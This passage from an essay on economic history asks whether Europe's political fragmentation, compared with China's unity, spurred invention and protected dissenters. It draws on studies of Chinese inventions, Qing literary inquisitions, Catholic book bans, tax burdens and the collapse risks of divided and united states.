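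Mokyr's argument relies on people being able to move, but *Political Fragmentation and the Spatial Allocation of Human Capital* (2026) presents evidence that Europe's borders discouraged highly skilled people from migrating, and that where such people lived affected how well each region did. Borders could have protected the few who fled across them while also keeping others from moving to where their skills would be most useful. The market for ideas could still have worked if books and letters crossed borders more easily than their authors did.

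### Size against incentive

Political unity also has an advantage, because a larger population gains more from each invention. Ideas are non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much for everyone else. Lagerlof (2014), in *Population, technology and fragmentation*, builds a growth model around the resulting trade-off. Unified regions benefit from their scale, while divided regions waste resources on armies but give their rulers a stronger incentive to invest in technology. The model is meant to explain why the technological leaders of earlier ages were usually empires, whereas the Industrial Revolution began in divided Europe.

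A calculation separate from Lagerlof's model shows why communication matters. Suppose a united continent produces 100 useful ideas in a decade and everyone can use them all. If it were divided into five equal states, each would produce 20. The table shows how much more inventive people would have to become for each state to have 100 ideas again.

| Share of ideas that cross borders | Ideas available to each state | Inventiveness needed to match the united continent |
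|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 times as high |
| Half | 60 | 1.67 times as high |
| Nine-tenths | 92 | 1.09 times as high |
| All | 100 | The same |

To compensate for division, competition has to make people five times as inventive if ideas don't cross borders, but only slightly more inventive if nearly all ideas do. Printing and better postal services may therefore have made division an advantage in early modern Europe, which would help explain why empires had been more inventive before then.

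Diamond reaches a similar conclusion without a model. He argues for a principle of optimal fragmentation, under which innovation is fastest at an intermediate degree of division, if the competing groups communicate freely. He thinks China was too united and India too divided.

Diamond developed the idea for businesspeople who had written to him about his book, and he applied it to companies. Germany had about a thousand breweries, but their productivity was only 43 per cent of the American industry's. Local loyalties and beer purity laws protected most of them from competition, so division kept them small without creating much rivalry. Diamond contrasts Silicon Valley, where rival companies exchange people and ideas, with the more secretive firms along Route 128 near Boston, which fell behind. He also praises Microsoft for letting small teams pursue their own ideas while keeping communication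 open between them.

These comparisons illustrate the principle but don't test it. Diamond drew some of them from conversations with people in the industry, and he does not say how anyone could identify the best degree of division in advance. The Microsoft example also suggests that some benefits of division may not require separate owners, since a company can encourage competition inside while facing little outside. Later in 1999, the year of the lecture, an American judge found that Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. Diamond makes an exception for war, when he thinks a country needs more central control and its armed services should not compete fiercely.

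### Ten thousand Chinese inventions

China and Europe differed in religion, family life and much else besides government, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of political division. Yasheng Huang, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, avoids part of this problem by comparing different periods of Chinese history. If division encourages invention, China's divided periods should have been its most inventive.

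Huang and his collaborators compiled 10,350 entries on Chinese inventions between the fifth century BCE and the nineteenth century CE, according to *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), Jesus College, Cambridge's account of a lecture he gave there. They used two large reference works. One was *Science and Civilisation in China*, the series that the British biochemist Joseph Needham began, and the other came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *Autocracy and Stagnation*, a ChinaTalk interview, Huang said the work took six years and about 40 research assistants.

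Huang's Chinese Dynasty Inventiveness score is the number of inventions from a period divided by China's population at the time. It peaks between 220 and 580, when China was politically fragmented. Huang calls these centuries China's European moment, because kingdoms competed, ideas circulated more freely and talented people moved around. Other researchers found that later Chinese writers referred to texts from these centuries more than to those from any other era.

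After that the score falls. Needham and most later historians dated China's technological decline to the sixteenth or seventeenth century. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Reframing the Needham Question* (2025), Huang and his collaborators date its start to the late sixth century, about a thousand years earlier.

The basic score gives every invention the same weight, so a minor improvement to a tool counts as much as printing. Huang told ChinaTalk that the divided period still comes first when his team gives major inventions more weight. This supports the result, but the weighting requires a judgement about which inventions were major. The list also depends on other people's judgements. In another interview, The China Project's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, Huang said he had no independent way to second-guess Needham's decisions about what counted as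 an invention.

Population figures are even less certain. A Han census in 157 CE counted about 56 million people, and a Jin census in 280 counted about 16 million. War and disease killed many people in between, but many others had escaped registration. Dividing the same number of inventions by 16 million instead of 56 million makes a period look three and a half times as inventive. Huang uses historians' estimates, which try to correct for such gaps, but his audience in Cambridge still questioned whether the figures were good enough.

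Inventions per person may also be the wrong measure for some purposes. Everyone in a united country can use the same invention, so the total also matters. China had roughly twice as many people under the Song as under the Han. If inventions per person had fallen by a third while the population doubled, China would still have produced a third more inventions.

The surviving evidence is uneven too. Morgan's *Discerning Patterns in Medieval Chinese Polymathy Through Bibliometrics* draws on thousands of lost works, which gives an idea of how much has disappeared. Printing helped later books survive, which should favour the Song over the divided centuries. But any list of first inventions will tend to favour early periods, because a basic device can be invented for the first time only once. Dates are also uncertain, because historians often know only when a surviving text first mentions a device.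 A book from the divided period may describe something that craftsmen were already making under the Han.

The broader pattern matches political division only loosely. SCCEI's *Lessons of History* (2023), a report from a Stanford University centre on the Chinese economy, describes a lecture in which Huang placed China's most inventive era between the fourth century BCE and the sixth century CE. The Qin and Han empires ruled for more than four of those ten centuries. Only the finer comparison, which puts the peak after the Han fell in 220, links inventiveness to division.

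Huang also suspects the civil service examinations, which he thinks narrowed what educated men studied and believed. The Sui dynasty both reunited China and established the regular examinations, so we can't tell from a decline after the sixth century whether unity or the examinations were responsible. The period from 907 to 960 offers a small test, because China was divided again but the examinations and the narrower range of accepted ideas remained. Huang told The China Project that his data show no burst of invention in those years. He suggested that the period may have been too short, or that intellectual life had already closed. If the second explanation is right, division alone was not enough to revive invention.

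War may also have driven some of the invention. Huang's interviewer, Kaiser Kuo, pointed out that China's divided periods were also its most violent. Huang accepted the correlation and said his team planned to separate military inventions from the rest. If the peak remains in the civilian inventions, demand from armies can't be the whole explanation.

He has been fairly careful about what he claims the data prove. SCCEI reports that he found the decline was correlated with empire and conformity, and only potentially caused by them. The abstract for a Harvard talk, *Reframing the Needham Question* (2024), says the findings may revise settled views "if valid". The database is still better evidence than a few stories about ships and guns, because it covers many inventions, and nobody chose them to illustrate a theory.

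### Was the Song dynasty united?

The Song dynasty (960–1279) is the most awkward case for Huang, as he acknowledged to ChinaTalk. He credits it with gunpowder, printing and the compass, although the Chinese had already made gunpowder and printed from woodblocks under the Tang. The Song also had flourishing trade, large cities and Shen Kuo, a scholar whom admirers compare to Leonardo da Vinci. Yet Huang classes it as a unified empire moving towards a single ideology.

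Someone who credits invention to political division could count Song China as an example of division. The Song shared the region with the Liao empire to the north and the Western Xia to the north-west, and from 1005 it paid the Liao every year to keep the peace. The Jin dynasty conquered northern China in 1127, and the Song used gunpowder weapons against the Jin and later the Mongols. On this reading, China was inventive under the Song because it faced serious rivals.

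Both descriptions are reasonable, but if scholars can call the Song united when discussing its government and divided when discussing its inventions, no finding about the dynasty can count against the theory. They would need to choose a definition before looking at the results. If they counted the independent states within marching distance of one another, the Song would support the theory, but under the standard used for Huang's score, the dynasty is an exception.

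Koyama makes a narrower claim that avoids the dispute. He describes Song growth as what the historian Jack Goldstone calls an efflorescence, a period of prosperity based on trade and towns that does not lead to continuous growth. A large empire could clearly begin such a period, so Europe's division would have to explain why invention there kept going.

### Coal and colonies

Historians of the California school doubt that Europe was exceptional for very long. Their best-known member, Kenneth Pomeranz, argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the most advanced parts of China and Europe had similar economies until the late eighteenth century. Both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. Britain then escaped the shortage because accessible coal replaced firewood and American colonies supplied sugar, cotton and timber from what Pomeranz calls ghost acreage, overseas land that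 substituted for land at home.

*A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (Aoki, 2021) turns the argument into a growth model with farming and manufacturing. Farms need land, workers and some manufactured goods. Manufacturing needs only workers, and becomes more productive with experience. At first everyone has to farm, and income per person stays constant. A large addition of land then lets some people leave farming. As manufacturing improves, it supplies farms with more goods, so more workers can leave, and income per person begins to grow at a roughly steady rate.

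The number of states plays no part in this process, so a united empire that acquired the same land would grow too. But the model takes the new land as given and doesn't explain why Europeans were the ones who obtained it. Scheidel argues that competition drove them overseas, and he doubts that an empire would have made the effort. His argument is strong for colonies but much weaker for coal, which Britain had regardless of who ruled Europe.

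The date of the divergence is also in dispute. Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues estimate that income per person in western Europe began rising much earlier than the California school believes. Koyama points out that even a late divergence could have old causes, because institutions can develop for centuries before they affect incomes. But many parts of western Europe remained poorer than the most advanced Asian societies for centuries after Rome fell, which left plenty of time for something else to cause the divergence.

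### Divided regions that did not industrialise

Political division alone does not seem to have been enough to start an industrial revolution. Southern India and South-East Asia were usually divided too, yet neither industrialised before Europeans arrived in force. Diamond may be right that India was too divided. But without a way to determine beforehand how much division is too much, he could give the same explanation for any divided region that failed to industrialise.

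Hoffman gives a more specific reason. Indian rulers in the eighteenth century fought often and used guns, but they struggled to raise money, so India did not meet one of his four conditions. Mokyr's conditions are less helpful here, because scholars across India shared Sanskrit, and many also used Persian, which gave them something like Europe's common learned culture. India is also an imperfect example of division, since the Mughal empire ruled most of it by about 1700.

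Small states could grow rich but were hard to defend. Koyama reports that income per person in fifteenth-century Italy was higher than Britain's at any time before about 1800, and that classical Greece grew for several centuries. Both were divided into rich city-states, which attracted powerful neighbours and eventually couldn't afford to defend themselves. Koyama thinks later Europe was unusual because its competing states were of medium size. This strengthens Diamond's idea of an intermediate level of division, because a state has to be large enough to survive.

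The pattern inside Europe supports the theory less. Germany and Italy were the most divided parts of the continent, and they industrialised later than Britain, which had a single parliament from 1707. Supporters can reply that Britain benefited from rivals abroad and did not need to be divided itself. That is consistent with the mechanisms, but it means the deciding factor is whether a state has serious competitors, and internal division may add little.

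Most of the argument still rests on comparing Europe with China. The two also differed in religion, marriage customs, legal traditions, coal deposits and access to the Atlantic, and a comparison of two cases can't tell these causes apart. Hsia and Schäfer (2019), in *History of Science, Technology, and Medicine*, note that historians disagree even about whether to ask why modern science arose in Europe and not elsewhere. Koyama finds the emphasis on division fairly persuasive, but he concedes that researchers "don't know 'how much it mattered'" and haven't worked out which developments required it and which it merely influenced along with many other factors. He also wants much more work on India and the Middle East.

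Modern China has grown quickly under one government, which seems to contradict the theory. Huang told The China Project that the country's success after 1978 owed a good deal to outsiders. Chinese scientists trained at foreign universities, and companies such as Huawei worked with foreign firms. A united country could gain from competition and freedom elsewhere because the rest of the world remained divided.

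## Did unified empires silence dissent more effectively?

European rulers censored books and punished heretics, as Chinese emperors did. The argument for division is that European rulers seldom acted together, so a condemned writer could move or publish abroad. If this explanation is right, European censorship should have succeeded only where leaving was hard. Economists have tested parts of that prediction with large collections of books and biographies.

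### Crossing the border

The French Protestant philosopher Pierre Bayle lost his post in 1681, when Louis XIV closed the academy where he taught. He moved to Rotterdam and published attacks on religious persecution, and French readers obtained them illegally. The French authorities couldn't reach him, but they arrested his brother, who died in prison. John Locke left England for the Dutch Republic in 1683, while the government was rounding up his political allies. The English asked the Dutch to hand him over, and he hid for a time under a false name. He wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* while living in the Republic.

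The Inquisition, the Church's court for heresy, convicted Galileo in 1633, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest, mostly near Florence. But he got his last major book out of Italy, and a printer in Leiden published it in 1638.

Moving did not always protect a dissenter. Giordano Bruno, a friar who argued that the universe was infinite, had lived in Geneva, Paris, London and several German towns before he returned to Italy and settled in Venice. Venice was independent of the pope, but it arrested him and sent him to Rome. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) reports that he spent eight years in prison there before the authorities burned him in 1600. Michael Servetus, a Spanish physician who rejected the doctrine of the Trinity, escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553 and reached Protestant Geneva, where the city council burned him for the same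 heresy. A border protected a dissenter only if the government on the other side refused to cooperate with his pursuers.

### What the examinations taught people to want

China's civil service examinations shaped people long before they had anything to publish. The system began in 587, according to a University of Oxford summary of Yasheng Huang's book, and lasted until 1905. Boys might start preparing at three or four years old, and for most of the system's history they studied mainly the Confucian classics. Huang told ChinaTalk that this gave educated men similar skills and ideology. The prospect of government office also drew talented people away from trade, organised religion and political opposition.

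Huang credits the examinations with spreading literacy, even among women, who could not sit them but had to teach their sons. He and Clair Yang found that family background had no detectable effect on marks in the first two rounds, which were anonymous. Candidates from wealthy families did worse in the final round, where the emperor presided and knew who they were. Huang infers that emperors avoided giving high office to men with power bases of their own. He reports that coups became rarer after the examinations began, and that ministers who fell out with the emperor tended to resign, whereas earlier emperors had often executed them.

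These patterns suggest obedience, but they can't show whether officials believed what they had memorised. The examinations also can't explain why some dynasties tolerated much more argument than others, because candidates studied broadly the same classics under the Ming and the Qing. Private academies flourished in the late Ming, and scholars used them to discuss ideas and influence policy. The Qing, whose Manchu rulers conquered China from the north-east in 1644, closed the academies and began to police what people wrote.

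### The Qing literary inquisitions

A literary inquisition was a prosecution for something a person had written or said. According to Xue and Koyama (2019), in *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, a case began when somebody, often a neighbour with a grudge, reported a suspicious text to a local official. The official could pass it up through the prefecture and the province to the emperor, who made the final decision.

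Writers under the Qing dynasty could not be sure what would give offence. One man was executed for a verse in which a clear wind cannot read but keeps turning the pages of his book. The character for "clear" is also the dynasty's name, so the authorities took the line as a joke about uncultured Manchus. Another writer also used the phrase "clear wind", but the emperor reprieved him at the last moment, remarking that poets could hardly avoid it.

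Wang Xihou, a 64-year-old maker of dictionaries, had commented on a dictionary commissioned by the Qianlong emperor's grandfather. Provincial officials found nothing wrong with Wang's book, but the emperor had him and all his sons executed and 21 other relatives enslaved. The emperor also nearly executed the governor who had missed the offence. Chinese governors therefore risked their own lives if they went easy on a suspect, whereas a Venetian magistrate could decline a request from Rome.

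Xue and Koyama collected 86 cases from 1661 to 1788 and compared prefectures, the administrative districts within each province. Cases arose where many people could write, so a simple comparison of prefectures with and without a case would be misleading. In 1700, the affected prefectures had three times as many charities as the others. The researchers therefore matched prefectures on population, farmland, terrain, courier routes and past success in the examinations. They then measured how each prefecture changed after its first case, compared with similar prefectures that never had a case or had not yet had one.

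The two economists counted scholars using a modern reference work on notable people of the Qing period, which lists writers, physicians, artists and others by home town. After a prefecture's first persecution case, the number of people aged 15 to 30 who went on to become notable fell by 36 per cent. The estimates for older people were smaller and too uncertain to rely on, possibly because most of them had already made their names. In their earlier paper, *The Literary Inquisition*, they found that persecution also reduced the number of examination candidates.

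The effect on local civic life lasted longer. Private charities that ran orphanages, fed the poor or paid for burials had no political role, so the emperor had no reason to suppress them. Yet affected prefectures had 38 per cent fewer of them. In 1700 the matched prefectures averaged about half a charity each, whether or not a case later occurred there. By 1850, those with a case averaged 3.4 and the rest 5.5. The victims were too few to account for the gap. Xue and Koyama think people became wary of organising anything with their neighbours, any of whom might inform on them.

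The matching leaves out some of the most scholarly prefectures because they had no close counterpart. A larger problem is that the study only compares prefectures within the same empire. If news of an execution frightened writers everywhere, including those in the comparison prefectures, the estimates understate the damage. The comparison also cannot show whether a divided China would have been freer.

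### Three thousand banned books

Between 1772 and 1783, the Qianlong emperor had officials gather books from across the country for an enormous official library. The editors approved about 10,000 titles and banned roughly 3,000. *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship* (Bai, Jia and Yang, 2024) uses this campaign to study what happened to later books on the same subjects. Chinese librarians had sorted books into about 50 standard categories for more than a thousand years, so the researchers could measure the share of each category that the censors banned. The censors banned books on military strategy and recent history heavily, but almost none on medicine.

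They then tracked 161,000 titles from the 1660s to the 1940s. Before the campaign, heavily and lightly censored categories had followed similar trends. From 1773 to 1839, a category whose banned share was 16 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher had about 18 per cent fewer titles than its earlier trend implied. Most of the loss came from books that did not resemble the banned ones, because publishers and authors kept well away from the forbidden subjects.

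The catalogue lists only books that survived, so it could exaggerate the fall if owners destroyed sensitive works. But the censored categories recovered after the 1840s, when foreign powers and civil war weakened the state, so interest in these subjects had lasted through two generations of reduced publication.

### Catholic censorship across borders

The Catholic Church tried to suppress dissent across Europe as the emperor did in China. The University of Paris issued the first formal index of forbidden books in 1544, and other universities, cities and inquisitions soon had their own. Rome published one in 1559, intending it for the whole Catholic world, but many Catholic rulers ignored it or adopted only the parts they liked.

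Becker and colleagues matched these lists with a catalogue of the known books printed in Europe up to 1650. For each index, they compared banned authors with other authors before and after the ban, in cities up to 500 kilometres away. Before 1544, a city had a 2.3 per cent chance of printing any given soon-to-be-banned author in a given decade. The Paris index reduced that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds.

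They also separated cities inside the state that issued an index from cities outside it. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of printing a banned author fell. An asterisk marks estimates too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

| Index | Cities in the same state | Cities in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Venice, 1549 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
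| Rome, 1559 | 0.4 | 0.5* |
| Antwerp, 1569 | 0.5* | 0.3* |
| Parma, 1580 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Munich, 1582 | 1.2 | 0.2* |

Bans usually had more effect at home than abroad, as the argument about exit predicts. But only the Munich index had a clear effect at home and almost none abroad. Several of the others also reduced printing in neighbouring states, perhaps because those states had adopted similar lists. Louvain's index, for example, came only two years after the one from Paris.

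Some of the evasion happened inside a single country. When Paris became too strict, part of its book trade moved to Lyon and Montpellier, which had the same king but were far from the Paris theologians. Other work went to Holland. Becker and colleagues found that cities in the German lands that printed banned authors attracted more notable thinkers, although the thinkers may have come for other reasons.

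Spain is the clearest case of successful control. Its 1551 index of banned books made little measurable difference, probably because the Spanish Inquisition had operated since 1478 and left little to suppress. Spanish printers never published more than one of the ten leading Protestant authors in any five-year period. Importing books was also difficult. Reading Religion's review of *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands* describes two Antwerp printers who knew the Spanish market well but could not get around the tighter controls of the late 1550s.

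Venice shows how quickly a state could stop sheltering dissent. According to *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, by Comino, Galasso and Graziano, Venetian printers faced very little censorship until 1547, when a sudden shift in the European balance of power changed the republic's relations with the pope. Venice remained as independent as before but became more willing to help him.

### Italy's lost scholars

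Italy was divided into several states throughout this period, so its history helps show whether political division was enough to protect dissent. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, traced members of Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750 and counted their publications, including later editions, in modern library catalogues. The median fell from 93 publications for Italian scholars of 1470–1539 to 27 for those of 1680–1749, while in Britain it rose from 77 to 137.

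The Church banned many of the best-known authors. The median censored scholar active in 1470–1539 had almost 1,200 publications. The gap in publications between censored and uncensored scholars then narrowed, possibly because the ablest people had moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, a capable mathematician in seventeenth-century Rome, gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law.

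Blasutto and de la Croix built a model to estimate how much of Italy's decline was due to censorship. Each generation learns from the books that the previous one left, and printers choose between works that conform to Church doctrine and works that do not, depending on which are better. If *m* is the non-conformist share in one generation and censors remove a fraction *β* of non-conformist books, the share in the next generation is

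(1 − *β*)*m*² / [(1 − *β*)*m*² + (1 − *m*)²]

When more printers produce non-conformist books, the next generation has more good ones to learn from and produces better ones itself. Without censorship, non-conformist work spreads if its share starts above 50 per cent and dies out if it starts below. Censors removed an estimated 18 per cent of non-conformist books, which raises the threshold to 1 / (2 − 0.18), or about 55 per cent. The estimated share in 1470–1539 was 52 per cent, so a fairly mild policy was enough to turn growth into decline. By 1680–1749 the share was 29 per cent, instead of the 62 per cent it would have reached without censorship.

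The researchers conclude that the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher without censorship. That means roughly six times as many publications, which is more than the gap between Italy and Britain. An effect this large is hard to accept at face value. It depends on a starting share that the researchers inferred from the model, and a share just below 50 per cent would have led to decline even without censorship. It is more believable that censorship reduced publication than that it did so by this much, since falling incomes had only about a quarter as much effect in the same model, and printers' records independently show that bans worked.

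Italy's division into several states was not enough to protect its scholars from censorship, because every state had to deal with the same Church. Blasutto and de la Croix think that division limited the damage, since a government that felt mistreated could shelter authors and printers, and the Church therefore had to limit its demands on each state. But their map shows censored scholars from every part of the peninsula.

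### How thorough was imperial control?

Xue and Koyama describe the Qing state's interference in local life as sporadic and poorly informed. Their 86 cases average about one every eighteen months, in a country that had some 300 million people by 1800. Bai and colleagues report that many banned books survived, because woodblock printing needed little equipment and small private printers worked all over the country. Fear made up for some of this weakness, because although most banned books led only to confiscation, nobody could tell in advance which would lead to an execution.

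Unofficial scholarship survived as well. Gu Yanwu, who stayed loyal to the Ming, went to prison in 1655 and later withdrew from public life, but he kept writing. His contemporary Huang Zongxi argued for legal limits on the emperor's power. Xue (2026), in *Predecessors to Qing fiscal conservatism*, places both men in a tradition that influenced Qing efforts to protect farmers from heavy taxes. The Qing never accepted Huang's limits on the throne, however.

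Small states could watch people more closely than any emperor. Geneva had around 13,000 inhabitants in Servetus's time, and a court of pastors and elders met every week to question residents about missed sermons, quarrels and dancing. An average Qing prefecture had more than a million people. Someone who mainly wanted to be left alone might have been safer in rural China than in a strictly religious European town.

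Some of the people who crossed European borders were forced out. Spain expelled its Jews in 1492, and from 1609 it expelled about 300,000 descendants of Muslims. In the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, rival rulers agreed that each German prince could impose either Catholicism or Lutheranism on his lands, and that subjects who objected had a legal right to sell their property and leave. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, he also forbade ordinary Protestants to emigrate, but well over 100,000 left anyway.

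### What protected dissenters

These studies do not show that the Qing suppressed particular books or subjects more effectively than Catholic Europe did. The Paris index cut the printing of banned authors by two-thirds, but this can't be compared directly with the Chinese figure of 18 per cent, which measures the loss of titles across whole subjects. The stronger evidence for political division is that the damage in Europe stayed regional. In Blasutto and de la Croix's data, the share of published European scholars working in Italy fell from half in 1400–69 to 14 per cent in 1680–1749, while the European total grew from 421 to 5,602. Better records explain some of that growth, but scholarship had clearly continued outside Italy, in places such as Britain and Holland, which had no equivalent within Qing China.

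The number of states explains little by itself. Italy had several, yet its scholars still retreated into safer work, while printers in France could escape the Paris theologians without leaving the kingdom. Ming China was as united as Qing China but for long periods much more tolerant. Extra states help dissenters mainly by making it more likely that one of them will refuse to cooperate with the censor.

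The difficulty and risk of reaching such a place fit the evidence better. A French printer had Lyon or Holland nearby, while a Chinese author's relatives would suffer for anything he published. China's treaty ports, which foreign powers forced open after 1842, offer a rough test. Before then, publishing in heavily censored subjects had fallen by about 13 per cent both in these cities and elsewhere. Afterwards it recovered in the ports but kept declining elsewhere. Foreigners in the ports lived under their own laws, so the emperor's officials had less control there. However, Bai and colleagues attribute the recovery to several upheavals that weakened the state, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of easier escape from the censors.

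Being able to leave easily did most to keep dissenters alive and writing, but they could change the country they had left only if their work could return to it. When the Ming fell, the scholar Zhu Shunshui took refuge in Japan, where educated people could read Chinese, and became an adviser to a powerful lord. He influenced Japanese historians, but hardly anyone in China read him until the last years of the Qing. Bayle's books, by contrast, went back to France within months.

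## What did division cost, and what did unity provide?

Louis XIV's armies overran much of the Dutch Republic nine years before Pierre Bayle took refuge there. Staying independent was expensive, and in 1700 the Dutch paid about twenty times as much tax per head as the Qing emperor's subjects. Whatever Europeans gained from having many rulers, they also had to pay expenses like these, which people in a united China mostly avoided. But when the Chinese state failed, it could fail across the whole country at the same time.

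### The price of rivalry

*Before and Beyond Divergence* (Rosenthal and Wong, 2011) argues that Europe was poor for much of its history because it was at war. The major powers were fighting about half the time, and their armed forces took between 70 and 90 per cent of government revenue. The Qing army may have been the largest in the world, yet in the mid-eighteenth century it cost about 23 million taels of silver a year, a little over half of the state's routine revenue. That left money for officials, famine granaries and flood defences.

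No European ruler could safely cut military spending alone. Poland had a weak army, and its neighbours divided the country among themselves. Small states had to tax hardest, because an army strong enough to stop France cost much the same whatever the size of the state paying for it. Around 1700 the British Isles had about 9 million people and France had twice as many, so French ambitions largely determined what the British paid.

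Ko and colleagues compare tax revenue per person, in grams of silver.

| | 1700 | 1750 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 210.6 | 189.4 | 228.2 |
| England | 91.9 | 109.1 | 172.3 |
| France | 43.5 | 48.7 | 77.6 |
| Spain | 28.6 | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| European average | 52.1 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
| China | 10.4 | 11.8 | 9.2 |

The average European paid about five times as much tax in silver as the average Chinese in 1750, and more than eight times as much in 1780. Silver may have bought more in China, so the researchers also compared taxes with the cost of bare subsistence. In 1750 the average European tax was 27 per cent of that cost and the Chinese tax was 6 per cent. Despite taxing people less, the Qing ruled such a large country that they collected more revenue in total than any of the four European states in the table.

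Division also hurt trade. Rosenthal and Wong found few, if any, tolls or tariffs on goods moving within China, whereas European governments taxed trade heavily to pay for their wars. European governments also debased their coins and defaulted on their debts.

Other costs of European rivalry fell on people who had no part in it. The competition that Scheidel credits with driving Europeans overseas was a catastrophe for the people they conquered and for the roughly 12.5 million Africans whom slave traders shipped across the Atlantic. But unity at home did not make an empire peaceful abroad. In the 1750s, Qing armies destroyed the Zunghars, a people of the western steppe, and most Zunghars died.

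### A large market at peace

Chinese merchants could sell across a territory larger than western Europe, and regions could specialise in what they produced best. Rosenthal and Wong think this made China's economic centres more efficient and prosperous than Europe's in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The Qing tried to promote growth by encouraging farming, keeping taxes low and leaving internal trade alone. Adam Smith recommended roughly the same policies to European governments, but they could not afford to adopt them.

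Rosenthal and Wong still have to explain why Europe industrialised first, and their answer begins with where workshops were located. Food and labour were cheaper in the countryside, while loans and equipment were cheaper in towns. Suppose a worker costs 12 in town and 10 in the country, and a unit of equipment costs 1 in town and 2 in the country. A workshop that uses 1.5 units of equipment per worker then spends 13.5 per worker on labour and equipment in town and 13 in the country, so its owner chooses the country. If the danger of looting raises the rural cost of equipment to 3 per unit, the rural total rises to 14.5 and the owner moves behind the town walls.

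War has made this owner worse off, because 13.5 is more than 13. But labour is now expensive and equipment is cheap, so he has a reason to replace workers with machines. On this account, Europe's machinery was an accidental result of its insecurity and brought no clear advantage until after 1750. Wong concluded in History News Network's *Why Did China Fall Behind Europe?* that "Europe succeeded despite rather than because of political competition."

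The evidence is less developed than the theory. Reviewing *Before and Beyond Divergence*, the economic historian Debin Ma (2012) objected that the book relies heavily on war but gives no comparative figures for the frequency, length or cost of wars. He also found it odd that the book uses peace within England to help explain why England industrialized, and peace within China to explain why China didn't. Another review, *War, Capital, and Wages* (2013), argued that the logic of the book's models sometimes seems to outweigh the facts.

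Ma's most serious objection is that Rosenthal and Wong treat low taxes as good government, while many historians see them as a sign that the Qing state was too weak to collect more, and that local officials kept much of what people paid. The Common Reader's *Why Europe got rich, and China didn't* reports that Chinese revenue eventually fell below 2 per cent of national income. A government with so little money is pleasant to live under in peaceful times, but may be unable to respond to a large rebellion or invasion.

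### Fewer wars, but worse ones

China had such rebellions and invasions, and Ma thinks Rosenthal and Wong pay too little attention to them. Ko and colleagues find that wars between settled states were more common in Europe, but that most of the deadliest wars before 1750 were in China. Five wars in China killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe. Among European wars, only the Thirty Years War of 1618–48 was as deadly as the worst Chinese ones.

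The Chinese wars were so destructive because they brought down an entire empire or nearly did. The Tang emperor Xuanzong gave his frontier generals wide powers so that they could respond faster to attack. The strongest of them, An Lushan, turned his army against the court in 755, and the war lasted until 763. Most victims of such wars died of hunger and disease. When an empire's government broke down, officials stopped moving grain and maintaining the dikes across a vast area.

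All these death tolls are rough, and Ko and colleagues call them "highly speculative". The Tang census counted about 53 million people just before An Lushan's revolt and about 17 million in 764, but much of the drop came from people the government could no longer find. The researchers argue that only the relative scale matters for their purpose. Even so, a threshold of five million deaths favours Europe. Ten wars that killed a million people each would not be counted, although together they would have killed as many people as two wars that just reached the threshold.

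The choice of 1750 also matters. China's Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64 probably killed at least 20 million people, but the two world wars later killed tens of millions in Europe. Division kept Europe's wars comparatively small only while armies were slow and had weak weapons.

A second test is population. The historian Dieter Kuhn estimates that China lost roughly 30 million people between 1223 and 1292, during and after the Mongol invasions, leaving 75 million. It may have lost up to another quarter of its population when the Mongol dynasty fell in the next century. After the fall of Rome, Europe's population collapsed across the whole continent only once, during the Black Death.

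The timing fits a political explanation. Ko and colleagues see no clear difference in how much the two populations varied before 400, when empires ruled both China and Europe, or from 400 to 600, when both were divided. China's population became more volatile than Europe's only after the two regions took different political paths. But the estimates are 50 to 200 years apart, and the comparison covers only two regions.

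These collapses may also have slowed invention. Before printing was widespread, much technical knowledge existed only in the memory and skill of craftsmen. It accumulated slowly as the population grew and could be lost quickly when many people died. Ko and colleagues conjecture that this is one reason China, which by one account came close to industrialising, lost its technological lead after the Mongol conquests. This would explain China's slowdown without assuming that emperors stifled invention.

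### Many small losses or one large one

Two systems can lose the same number of people on average and still carry very different risks. Suppose each system has ten regions of 10 million people. In the divided system, each region has its own government, with an independent 10 per cent chance per century of a collapse that kills half the region's people. In the united system, one government rules all ten regions, with the same 10 per cent chance per century of a collapse that kills half of everyone.

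| | Divided | United |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per century | 5 million | 5 million |
| Chance of a century without a collapse | 35 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Chance of losing 25 million or more | about 0.2 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Chance of losing 50 million | 1 in 10 billion | 10 per cent |

Unity looks better in most centuries. Somebody living under it would probably never see a collapse, while a state somewhere in a divided system would collapse in nearly two-thirds of centuries. But the collapsed state's neighbours could take in refugees, resettle empty land and teach lost skills.

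Koyama reports a similar argument by the political economist Hilton Root, who compares China to a network in which every route runs through one hub. Such a network is efficient but less resilient than one with many connections between its members. Writers on AI warn of the same weakness when they say that a single project would be a single point of failure.

In practice, division probably does worse on average than the table assumes, because rival states fight each other and pay for duplicate armies. If rivalry raised each region's risk from 10 to 15 per cent, average deaths would rise from 5 million to 7.5 million. Accepting those extra deaths might still make sense if nobody could recover from the worst case.

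All of this assumes that regions collapse independently. If a collapse in any one region spread to the other nine, the divided system would lose half its people in 65 per cent of centuries, compared with 10 per cent for the united system. The Black Death spread this way, and Europe's borders did little to stop it. Division therefore protects people much better from the failure of a government than from anything that crosses borders on its own.

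### Too small to defend

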